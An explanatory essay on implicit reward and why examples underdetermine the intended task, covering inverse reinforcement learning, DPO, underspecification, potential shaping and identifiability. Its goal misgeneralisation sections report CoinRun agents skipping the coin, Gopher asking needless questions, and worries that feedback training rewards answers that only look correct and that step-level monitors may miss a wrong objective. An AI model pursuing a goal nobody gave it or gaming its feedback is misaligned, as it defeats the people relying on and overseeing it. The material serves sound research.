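# Implicit reward and the information missing from examples

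## What a learner is given: examples, losses and rewards

Learning from examples lets a person teach a task without writing out its rules. The person shows what they want, say by labelling photographs or by driving a car while sensors record the drive, and a learning system extracts a general rule from the record. Much of modern machine learning works this way. The record is finite, and the system will later have to act in situations outside it. Usually many rules fit the record equally well but give different results in those situations.

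The *intended task* is what the person giving the examples wants done, including in situations the examples do not show. One precise way to describe a task is with a *reward function*, which scores situations and actions. When nobody has written one down, researchers speak of an *implicit reward*, a phrase they use for several different things. Distinguishing these meanings requires a few more terms.

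### Examples, policies and losses

The simplest kind of example is a labelled example, which pairs an input with the right output, such as a photograph with the word "horse". A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and actions in which someone performs the task. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) splits demonstrations into pairs of a situation and the action the expert took in it, which makes learning from them the same kind of problem as learning from labelled photographs.

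The system learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training improves the policy by reducing the value of a *loss function*, usually the error on the examples plus any added terms. *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, commonly uses the negative log-likelihood, as in *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025). For each recorded step, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, 0.5 adds about 0.69, and 0.01 adds about 4.6. Language models go through a similar stage, called supervised fine-tuning, after their first training on large amounts of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this stage as treating a curated answer as the target.

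This kind of loss measures how closely the learner agrees with the demonstrator at each recorded step, regardless of whether the task was completed.

### Rewards and decision processes

A reward function works differently. It scores situations and actions, and an *agent* (whatever chooses the actions) is to make the total over time large. The usual mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process*, which Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, define by five ingredients. There is a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions available in each state. A transition function gives the next state once the agent has acted. The reward function assigns the scores. Finally, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, so that the agent's total is

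r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten turns after the first counts for about a third as much as the same reward on the first turn. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that every such process has at least one optimal policy.

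Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function. A learner given demonstrations can instead imitate the expert or use *inverse reinforcement learning*. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes imitation as learning a policy that closely replicates an expert's behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then plans for that reward. A reward function can apply in states the expert never visited. In those states, an imitator can only extend the expert's habits, while a planner can work out a new course of action if it has the right reward.

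### Armstrong's rocket

Stuart Armstrong's *Goal completion* (2016) studies this with a small decision process. An AI has to drive a passenger in a rocket along an infinite line of squares to a space station and stop there. Each turn, it chooses an acceleration, a whole number from −3 to 3.

The state consists of the rocket's position, its velocity, whether the passenger is alive, and whether some dice in the windshield are still attached. The rocket starts at rest at position 0 with the passenger alive and the dice attached. Each turn, the position changes by the current velocity, and then the velocity changes by the chosen acceleration. An acceleration of 3 in either direction kills the passenger. Flying past the station makes the dice fall off. The AI knows all these rules.

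The AI also knows part of the reward, which is −1 for every turn until the rocket stops at the station. The true reward also subtracts 10 for an acceleration of 2 in either direction, which is uncomfortable for a living passenger, and 1,000 if the passenger dies. The state doesn't record discomfort, so discomfort appears only in the part of the reward function that the AI has not seen.

The demonstrations come from human pilots, who fly perfectly in this model. They accelerate by +1 for the first half of the trip and by −1 for the second half, with at most two turns of coasting. For a station nine squares away, Armstrong's rules give the following totals for the pilots' trip and for two faster ones.

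| Accelerations, turn by turn | Turns | Total under the stated reward | Total under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1 | 6 | −6 | −6 |
| +2, 0, +1, −1, −2 | 5 | −5 | −25 |
| +3, 0, 0, −3 | 4 | −4 | −1,004 |

An agent that maximised the stated reward alone would fly the four-turn trip and kill the passenger. Armstrong proved that under the true reward, accelerations of 2 and 3 are never optimal if the station is fewer than 250,000 squares away. He needed the limit because over a huge distance the time saved outweighs the penalty for a death, and constant accelerations of 3 become optimal. He conceded that even his "true" reward function therefore did not fully capture what he wanted.

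In every demonstration the passenger stays alive and the dice stay attached, so two of the four state entries never change and look identical in the record. Only one of them carries a penalty, which is 1,000. Armstrong asked whether the AI could tell which one it is, and whether it could discover the passenger's discomfort, which no state entry registers. The pilots' avoidance of the faster accelerations is evidence of something, but the demonstrations don't explain why they avoid them.

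The answer matters only when *deployment conditions*, the situations in which the system acts after training, differ from *training conditions*, the situations the examples came from. Suppose a rocket is three squares short of the station at velocity 3. Braking by 3 stops it exactly at the station but kills the passenger. Any other choice carries it past the station and loses the dice. No demonstration contains this state, because a pilot who brakes by at most 1 per turn needs six squares to stop from that speed. A learner that valued the dice but not the passenger could match the pilots on every recorded trip, yet in this state it would brake by 3 and kill the passenger.

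*What are some non purely sampling ways to do deep RL*, a question posted on an alignment forum, points out that if two reward functions give equivalent samples in training but diverge elsewhere, a model that sees only the samples cannot know which one to follow, even if it is in some sense trying to do the right thing. Designers cannot rule this out by listing every situation beforehand. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that robots working outside controlled factories inevitably meet new combinations of tasks and constraints that nobody can specify exhaustively in advance.

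"Goal completion" was Armstrong's name for giving an AI a partial goal and having it infer the missing parts from human behaviour. One reader objected that every non-trivial goal relies on background knowledge, so giving an AI any goal would count as goal completion. Armstrong agreed "in a sense" and replied that he wanted to automate the process. In a follow-up *Goal completion* post on algorithms, he argued that the partial goal helps most when there are few demonstrations or when several reward functions would lead to the same behaviour. Charlie Steiner took up a related problem in *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* (2018), which examined a design that first learns a model of the world and then learns a concept of good behaviour from labelled examples. In *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (2019), Steiner quoted the earlier post's main objection, that the concept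 people want to convey is "a very small target to hit" and many other hypotheses match the examples about as well. He added that what people judge to be good shifts with context, much as what they would call a "heap" does, and that there may be no unique thing the person intended. The same caution applies to the phrase "intended task" wherever it appears. Armstrong's rocket example avoids this difficulty by stipulating a true reward.

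### Three meanings of "implicit reward"

In ordinary speech, the implicit part of a request is whatever the speaker leaves unsaid. An *unstated preference* is the part of what a person wants that neither instructions nor examples state. In the rocket example, it is the wish that the passenger survive whatever manoeuvres the trip requires. The stated reward omits this wish, and a set of trips on which nobody dies doesn't state it either. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* explains that such gaps are common because people easily forget to mention things that should stay the same, since there are so many of them and they normally stay that way anyway. In its example, a robot waiter earns 1 point for each dish served, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning on that reward is indifferent to everything else in the room.

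An *inferred reward*, the output of inverse reinforcement learning, is a reward function under which the given demonstrations would be good or optimal behaviour. It may or may not include the unstated preference. Suppose the rocket's AI infers a penalty of 1 per turn and a penalty of 10 for any acceleration of 2 or 3, with no term for the passenger. All the pilots' trips are optimal under this function, but it is still badly wrong, because an agent that maximised it would sacrifice the passenger's life to save eleven turns. The motive for inferring rewards anyway, according to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), is that people find it hard to specify the correct function by hand. Demonstrations are only one of the sources of evidence the paper lists. People also reveal something about the reward when they compare two outcomes, push a robot away or switch it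 off.

The *reward implied by a loss* is the reward function that, when maximised, would give the same policy, or the same training updates, as minimising that loss. It follows from the mathematics of training, so deriving it does not require inferring what anybody wants. For example, suppose a loss adds 1 for every recorded turn on which the rocket's acceleration differs from the pilot's. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising a reward of 1 for every recorded turn on which the two agree. This reward has no term for the station, time or the passenger, and it assigns no score to states outside the record.

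Recent work on language models mostly uses "implicit reward" in this last sense. The usual example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes how DPO rewrites the problem as a single loss, which avoids training a separate reward model and "induces an implicit reward". According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), that reward is a constant times the logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives to an answer divided by the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it. The more training has raised an answer's probability, the higher its reward. The formula alone does not show whether anyone wanted the answer.

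### Bayes' rule as the frame

A learner that faces several candidate tasks needs a way to weigh them. Bayes' rule supplies one. Belief in a possible task after seeing the examples is proportional to the prior belief in that task times the probability that a person with that task in mind would have given those examples. In symbols,

P(task | examples) ∝ P(examples | task) × P(task).

The last factor is the *prior*, how plausible each possible task is to the learner before it sees the examples. The factor before it is the *likelihood*, the probability of these examples if a particular task were intended. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all tasks turns them into probabilities.

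Ho and colleagues write inverse reinforcement learning in this form, with reward functions as the candidate tasks and a demonstrated path as the example. They model the expert as choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the best total reward still obtainable after that action and λ sets how careless the expert is. The likelihood of the path is the product of its actions' probabilities. If the expert has two actions whose Q values differ by 1, it picks the better one about 73% of the time when λ = 1, almost always when λ = 0.1, and only about 52% of the time when λ = 10. The same path is therefore stronger evidence about the reward if the learner assumes a more careful expert. For the prior, Ho and colleagues treat all candidate reward functions as equally plausible.

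The rule has only these two factors, so information missing from the examples has to enter through the likelihood or the prior. In the example of the passenger and the dice, suppose both candidate rewards include a penalty of 1 per turn and 10 for any acceleration of 2 or 3. The passenger reward adds a penalty of 1,000 for a death, and the dice reward adds the same penalty for losing the dice. A flawless pilot who simply flies the best trip would behave identically under either reward, so the likelihoods are equal. A learner therefore ends with the odds it started with, whether those were even or 99 to 1 for the passenger, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not change them.

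In other cases both factors affect the answer. A later *Goal completion* post, on noise and bias, describes a pilot who brakes by −1 twice where a single −2 would have done. The controls in this version of the rocket under-accelerate 5% of the time, so an intended −2 comes out as −1 and an intended −1 as 0. The pilot may dislike −2, or may have chosen −2, got −1 from the controls, and then finished the job with a second −1. If a pilot without the dislike would always have chosen −2, the observed actions have a probability of about 90% under the dislike explanation and just under 5% under the noise explanation, a ratio of 19 to 1. A learner would prefer the noise explanation only if it had considered that explanation more than 19 times as plausible beforehand. Armstrong thought there was a real danger of this in learners whose prior favours simple explanations, because an extra dislike makes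 the account of the pilot more complicated, and human wishes are complicated. He suggested dropping the preference for simplicity, at least for sets of human desires up to some reasonable size.

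## Why examples alone do not determine the task

The passenger and the dice in Armstrong's rocket illustrate *underdetermination*, the condition in which several tasks fit all the examples and disagree elsewhere. Everyday requests can leave the same gap. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, describe a user who enjoys tennis articles. This user may follow the professional circuit or may want a better serve, and a few tennis articles they liked might not settle whether they would also like tennis-themed satire. (The paper's remedy is to have a language model ask.)

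The same point applies to all learning from examples. Any set of examples is finite, so many rules agree on those examples and differ elsewhere. The examples give no reason to prefer one of these rules to another, so a learner that prefers one must get its preference from somewhere else. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule over another that fits the examples equally well.

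### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a person wants a program to sort emails into those to show at once and those that can wait. The program receives three yes/no facts about each message: whether a colleague sent it, whether the sender marked it urgent, and whether it has an attachment. These give 2³ = 8 kinds of message. A rule assigns "show" or "wait" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

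The person labels five of the eight kinds of message. Colleagues' urgent messages get "show" and their other messages get "wait", with or without an attachment. A stranger's non-urgent message without an attachment also gets "wait". These labels rule out 248 of the 256 rules. The other eight fit every label and differ only on the three unlabelled kinds, all of which come from strangers.

| What the rule shows at once | Stranger, urgent, attachment | Stranger, urgent, no attachment | Stranger, not urgent, attachment |
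|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages, and strangers' messages with attachments | show | show | show |
| Urgent messages | show | show | wait |
| Colleagues' urgent messages, and strangers' messages with attachments | show | wait | show |
| Urgent messages, except strangers' without attachments | show | wait | wait |
| Colleagues' urgent messages, and strangers' that are urgent or have an attachment but not both | wait | show | show |
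| Urgent messages, except strangers' with attachments | wait | show | wait |
| Colleagues' urgent messages, and strangers' non-urgent ones with attachments | wait | wait | show |
| Colleagues' urgent messages only | wait | wait | wait |

Each column contains four "show" and four "wait", so a vote among the surviving rules ties on every new kind of message. A sixth label would eliminate four of the eight rules, but the remaining four would split two to two on each kind still unlabelled. After seven labels, two rules would remain, and they would give the eighth kind different labels. The same problem remains with ten yes/no facts, which make 1,024 kinds of message. After a person has labelled 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ rules (about 16.8 million) still fit.

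If the person correctly labels whatever messages arrive, those labels have the same probability under each of the eight surviving rules. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the odds among the rules unchanged, as it did for the passenger and the dice.

The claim that the examples favour none of the surviving rules holds only if the person didn't choose the examples with a rule in mind. Someone choosing messages to teach a rule would choose different ones for different rules, so the choice would be evidence of which rule they meant. A learner can use that evidence only if it assumes something about how people choose examples, and it can't get that assumption from the labels.

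The claim that many rules fit assumes that the learner considers many rules. A program that considered only rules based on a single fact would be left with "show urgent messages", which would give it an answer for every new email. It would have no competing rules because of the restriction, which was in place before the person labelled anything.

### Grue, bias and no free lunch

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or if it is blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

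Goodman pointed out that the mention of a time in the definition of "grue", which makes the word seem contrived, depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. For a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", a thing is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t, so "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. Goodman's own solution was to trust the words that people have long used in predictions. That ranks the hypotheses by the history of a language, which nobody can learn by examining emeralds.

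Tom Mitchell brought the point into machine learning in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). He used "bias" for any basis, other than consistency with the training examples, for choosing one generalisation over another. He argued that a program with no bias could do no better on new cases than a program that stored its examples and looked them up. The email program that gives equal weight to all 256 rules has no bias in this sense, so it has the same limit.

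The best-known mathematical version is David Wolpert's 1996 *no-free-lunch theorem*. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* for problems with two possible labels. Every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all such problems, when every possible way of labelling the inputs counts equally.

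In the email example, whatever a learner guesses for the three unlabelled kinds, it gets all three right under one of the eight remaining rules, two right under three of them, one right under another three, and none right under the last. The average across the eight rules is 1.5 out of 3, both for a sophisticated learner and for a program that always answers "wait".

Goldblum and colleagues also describe a version, from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, that doesn't average over tasks. For every learner there is some task on which it probably does badly, even though another learner would do it perfectly.

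### The objection from structure

Real tasks aren't drawn at random from all possible labellings, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that the theorem therefore matters little in practice. They measure structure with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces a given string of data. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. Almost all strings lack such a short program, and at most 2⁻¹⁹ of them, or about one in 500,000, can be compressed by 20 bits or more. A uniform average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, which no method can learn.

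The paper used trained neural networks to compress the real labels of several tabular datasets and two standard image collections, and the labels shrank far below the size that random labels would need. This alone would show only that the world has patterns. The paper also claims that neural networks are already biased towards such patterns, and several experiments support this claim.

In one experiment, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained an image-recognition network on the pictures. The network still predicted well, even though its built-in assumptions about nearby pixels were useless for this data. In another experiment, they generated ten-symbol sequences from untrained language models with random weights. These models produced simple repeating sequences exponentially more often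 than complicated ones, and this bias was even stronger in trained models.

A learner with this preference also gets a mathematical guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of examples and K is a version of the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, in bits. With 20,000 examples and δ = 1%, a rule of 100 bits can do at most 4.3 percentage points worse on new cases than on the examples. For a rule of 1,000 bits the figure is 13.2 points, and for 10,000 bits it is about 42. Simple rules that fit many examples can be trusted, provided that the new cases come from the same source as the examples.

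The objection shows that the theorem, which averages uniformly over all tasks, doesn't imply that a general-purpose learner must fail on ordinary ones or that every new problem needs its own hand-built method. But the underdetermination argument still holds, because a preference for simplicity is a prior, and the networks in these experiments had it before they saw any data. Goldblum and colleagues don't deny this. They recommend building in a particular inductive bias, by using learners that can represent a wide range of rules and have a soft preference for simple ones.

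The simplest rule also may not be the intended one. In the email table, "show urgent messages" is the shortest rule, but a person who gets a lot of sales pitches marked urgent may well have meant the last rule, which shows only colleagues' urgent messages. The guarantee above doesn't determine which rule the person meant. If strangers' urgent messages make up 1% of the mail, the two rules differ on only 1% of cases, and both can easily satisfy the bound.

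Goodman's point about vocabulary also applies to Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the chosen programming language. If the email program had a ready-made field for "urgent and from a colleague", the last rule would be as short as "show urgent messages". For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a fixed amount. This difference hardly matters for the labels of a large image collection, but it can determine which of two short rules is shorter.

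### Three senses of "generalise well"

If all learning needs outside help, learning what people value might need nothing special. Charlie Steiner and a commenter debated this in 2019 under Steiner's post *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*. Steiner had warned that an AI scored only on prediction would come to describe people at a lower level than the one at which their values appear. It would then extend those values to new situations differently than people would.

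The commenter replied that everyone in machine learning knows generalisation is important, and asked whether better machine learning would solve the problem. They had never heard anyone in the field separate cases that concern human values from those that don't, since the same algorithms and tricks seem to work for both. The commenter borrowed an idea from the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow and described object recognition as learning human preferences about how to categorise images, which would make value learning another case of ordinary generalisation.

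Steiner agreed that generalisation matters but denied that it depends on the algorithm alone. His example was *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout improves image recognition because it favours smooth boundaries between categories. People expect it to work because they already know that the real boundaries are usually smooth. The commenter answered that such knowledge can also come from *transfer learning*, in which a system uses what it learned on other tasks or data.

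Steiner then distinguished three things that "generalise well" could mean for a system trained on a large set of human answers to moral questions:

1. The system predicts answers to further questions from the same source as the training set. Steiner thought most of the field was working on this.
2. The system infers a wider pattern from a limited set. His example was a system that learns to write the numbers 0 to 20 in binary and then has to write 21, or 33.
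3. The system gives better answers than the flawed ones it learned from, as when a program watches people play Atari games and then outplays them.

The binary example shows why progress on the first sense may not be enough for the second. Numbers up to 20 need at most five binary digits, but 33 needs six, so a system with five output places could score perfectly on every number from 0 to 20 and still be unable to write 33. Steiner thought a system would probably need a deliberately flexible design and some additional information to handle 33.

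The commenter accepted that the second sense was the one that mattered and suggested that a system could get from the second to the third by asking people about well-chosen cases. That narrows the disagreement a good deal. The argument from the email table applies in all three senses, so in that respect the commenter was right that value learning is a case of a general problem. But the senses differ in how easy it is to detect a mistake. For the first, a developer can set aside some examples before training and test the system on them, but this test can't reveal mistakes about situations that the examples never contained.

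### Models that tie in testing and diverge in use

An experiment by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), a large team mostly from Google, shows how little that kind of test can reveal. Their paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The team trained 50 image-recognition networks of a standard design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

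On ImageNet's standard test, the networks performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The team then tested them on damaged versions of the same photographs. When the images were heavily pixelated, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A network's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on the damaged images.

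The networks also disagreed about individual images. Two of them gave different answers on 16% of the standard test images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Thirty larger networks that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images showed the same pattern, with lower rates of disagreement.

Most of the fall from 75.9% to 19.7% was common to all 50 networks, so the seed can't have caused it. The seed accounts only for the spread among the networks. Because they varied this much on pixelated images, the standard photographs must not have fully determined how to handle such images, and the seed, an arbitrary number, helped determine it.

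The paper distinguishes this from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong rule scores best on the training data. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Those marks predicted the label in training, so the most accurate model had to use them. In an underspecified problem, a model with the right rule would score as well as the others, so the training procedure has no way to pick it out.

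D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism without a neural network by simulating an epidemic. They used a standard model in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. But in the model, about 30% of the population is sick at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. In the team's simulation, the fitting program's initial guess for D determined the forecast. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as how long patients carry the virus.

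### The coin at the end of the level

So far the learners have had labelled examples or measurements. An agent that learns from rewards can have the same difficulty even when the reward function is correct, because the agent sees only the rewards it collects in training. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of each level, a single coin lies at the far right, and the only reward is for collecting the coin.

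In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. The agents learned to play well. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, they still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same rewards in all 100,000 training levels.

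The paper calls this *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but gets a low reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. The paper contrasts this with an ordinary breakdown, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. A capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that has broken down.

Further tests showed that "get to the end" was only one of several rules that fitted. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the character stood at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the team made the wall permeable, the character reached it 114 times, and each time the actor went through it and kept going right. Although the two parts had trained together on the same rewards,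 the critic had learned to value the end wall in place of the coin, while the actor had learned to move right.

In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference must have come from the network's own bias.

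An agent can collect the coin without seeking it, because coins often lie on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the training and found that the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the random levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

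Langosco and colleagues found that when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents became much more likely to go after it. Those levels were like the labels for strangers' messages in the email table. This remedy is effective for a designer who already suspects that the agent might confuse the coin with the right-hand end, because the designer has to think of the wrong rule before knowing which levels would expose it.

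### Language models and the evidence since

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found similar behaviour in a language model given only examples. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, the computer asked for the value of each unknown and then gave the answer. Every expression contained exactly two unknowns.

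Gopher correctly handled problems with one or three unknown variables. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first". The prompt also stated the intended task, with an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but Gopher still followed the second rule.

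Another of their experiments shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training contains evidence against it. An agent in a grid world gained points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Some agents trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Shields had never earned points in training, so the agents had evidence that shields were not valuable in themselves. But preferring shields lowered their scores so little in the short episodes that training barely corrected the preference. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

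Later discussions still rely on these experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin example to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from *goal misspecification*, in which the training objective itself fails to capture what people want, and notes that a system can have both problems at once. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls the goal misgeneralisation studies, including CoinRun and Gopher, the most direct evidence that systems can form goals nobody gave them. These cases show that the failure is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often current systems fail this way, because they come from small game-playing networks and one older language model with ten examples in its prompt.

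The concern about current agents built on language models is mostly inferred from the same mechanism. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review from September 2026, warns that training on human feedback may reward answers that look correct, and that a small error in the learned goal can affect many later actions before anyone notices. One proposed safeguard is a *process reward model*, which scores each intermediate step of a system's work as well as the result. According to the review, the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. CoinRun suggests why detecting this would be hard. In the training levels, every move towards the right-hand end also brought the agent closer to the coin, so a judge that checked each move would have approved them all.

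## What demonstrations leave open about the reward

More examples would have helped the email program and the CoinRun agent. In inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, some uncertainty about the reward remains even with unlimited examples. Suppose a learner is given the demonstrator's whole policy, including the probability of each action in rare situations, and the effects of every action. Many reward functions would still explain that policy equally well.

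Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The simplest case is a reward of zero everywhere. All actions then earn the same reward, so every behaviour is optimal, including the one the learner observed. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), note that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. A learner can't solve the problem by reporting a constant reward whenever one fits. One always fits, so the learner would conclude that every demonstrator was indifferent to what happens.

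### Potential shaping

Other alternatives are harder to dismiss. For example, a commuter at home can take a bus to the office or walk to the station. From the station, she can take a train to the office or walk home. Her reward is 5 for the bus ride, 10 for the train ride and 0 for either walk, and the trip ends at the office. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the train route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the bus route is worth 5, so she takes the train.

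Now give each place a number Φ, its *potential*, with Φ = 0 at the office, where the trip ends. *Potential shaping* changes the reward for going from s to s′ by action a into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential is 0 at home and 20 at the station, walking to the station earns 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18, and the train ride earns 10 + 0 − 20 = −10. The table also includes a version with potentials of 9 and 10.

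| | Original reward | Φ = 0 at home, 20 at station | Φ = 9 at home, 10 at station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk from home to station | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Bus from home to office | 5 | 5 | −4 |
| Train from station to office | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Walk from station to home | 0 | −20 | −1.9 |
| Total for going by train | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Total for going by bus | 5 | 5 | −4 |

With the rewards in the middle column, the commuter loves reaching the station and hates the train. She boards it only because walking home and starting again is worse. The train is worth −10, and walking home is worth −20 + 0.9 × 9 = −11.9. The gap is 1.9, the same as under the original reward, where the two options are worth 10 and 8.1. In the last column, the potentials are the best totals she can get from each place under the original reward. Every step she takes then earns 0 and every step she avoids earns a negative reward, so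 an agent that maximised this reward would copy her.

Shaping never changes the best policy, because the potentials cancel along any path. Over two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, they add

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

Each further step cancels the leftover positive term and adds one with a higher power of γ. That term is zero once the trip ends and shrinks towards zero on an endless path. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s₀) from the total of every path that starts at s₀, which doesn't change how those paths rank.

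Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) for designers who add extra rewards to speed up learning. They traced some well-known bugs to extra rewards that lack this form. If the commuter received 18 for every arrival at the station and no penalty for leaving, she would do best to walk back and forth forever, for a total of about 95, compared with 27 for taking the train to work.

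Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, since it multiplies every policy's total reward by that number. According to Ng and colleagues, any change other than scaling and shaping can make a different policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the rewards that fit, the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from all others. If the commuter's rewards have to lie between −10 and 10, this rule gives 10 to both steps she takes and −10 to the bus and the walk home. The learner gets a single answer, but it rates the bus far too low, since her actual reward for it was 5.

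### Three models of the demonstrator

How much the learner can find out about the reward depends on its model of how the person chooses. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward function *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set of possible rewards. They worked out this set for the three most common models of the demonstrator.

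A learner that assumes the person acts optimally learns which actions are best in each state, but not how much worse the others are. The commuter's bus ride could be worth 5 or −1,000, since she would take the train either way.

In Ho and colleagues' model, the expert is fallible, or noisily rational, and λ sets how careless she is. With λ = 1, the commuter sets out for the station on about 98% of mornings, and once there boards the train about 87% of the time. Her occasional errors give the learner more information about her reward than flawless choices would. From her bus rides, the learner can infer that the bus is worth 4 less to her than the train journey, which rules out −1,000. Zero reward is also ruled out, because it would make her choose at random. If the learner knows λ, it can also recover the scale of the reward, since doubling all her rewards would raise the 87% to about 98%.

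In the third model, *maximum causal entropy*, the person maximises the usual total plus a bonus at each step for keeping the choice random. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify it with the example of choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. Someone with limited attention may prefer the direct train, because missing a connection would lose them more time than the faster route saves.

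Potential shaping remains undetectable under both noisy models, because the probabilities depend on the gaps between actions, which shaping doesn't change. Another change is undetectable under all three models. Suppose the train is late 10% of the time, and the reward depends on when it arrives. A reward of 12 for arriving on time and −8 for arriving late averages 10, as does a reward of 9 for arriving on time and 19 for arriving late. A person who decides by averages behaves the same under both, though only the first makes punctuality desirable. Skalse and colleagues call this change *S′-redistribution* and proved that it and potential shaping are the only changes that are undetectable under the noisy models.

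All this assumes that the learner knows the whole policy. A noisily rational person takes every action sometimes, so with enough demonstrations the learner would find out what the person does in every state they can reach. A person who acts optimally may never enter some reachable states, and the reward in those states can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make entering them worthwhile. The rocket that is three squares from the station at velocity 3 is in such a state.

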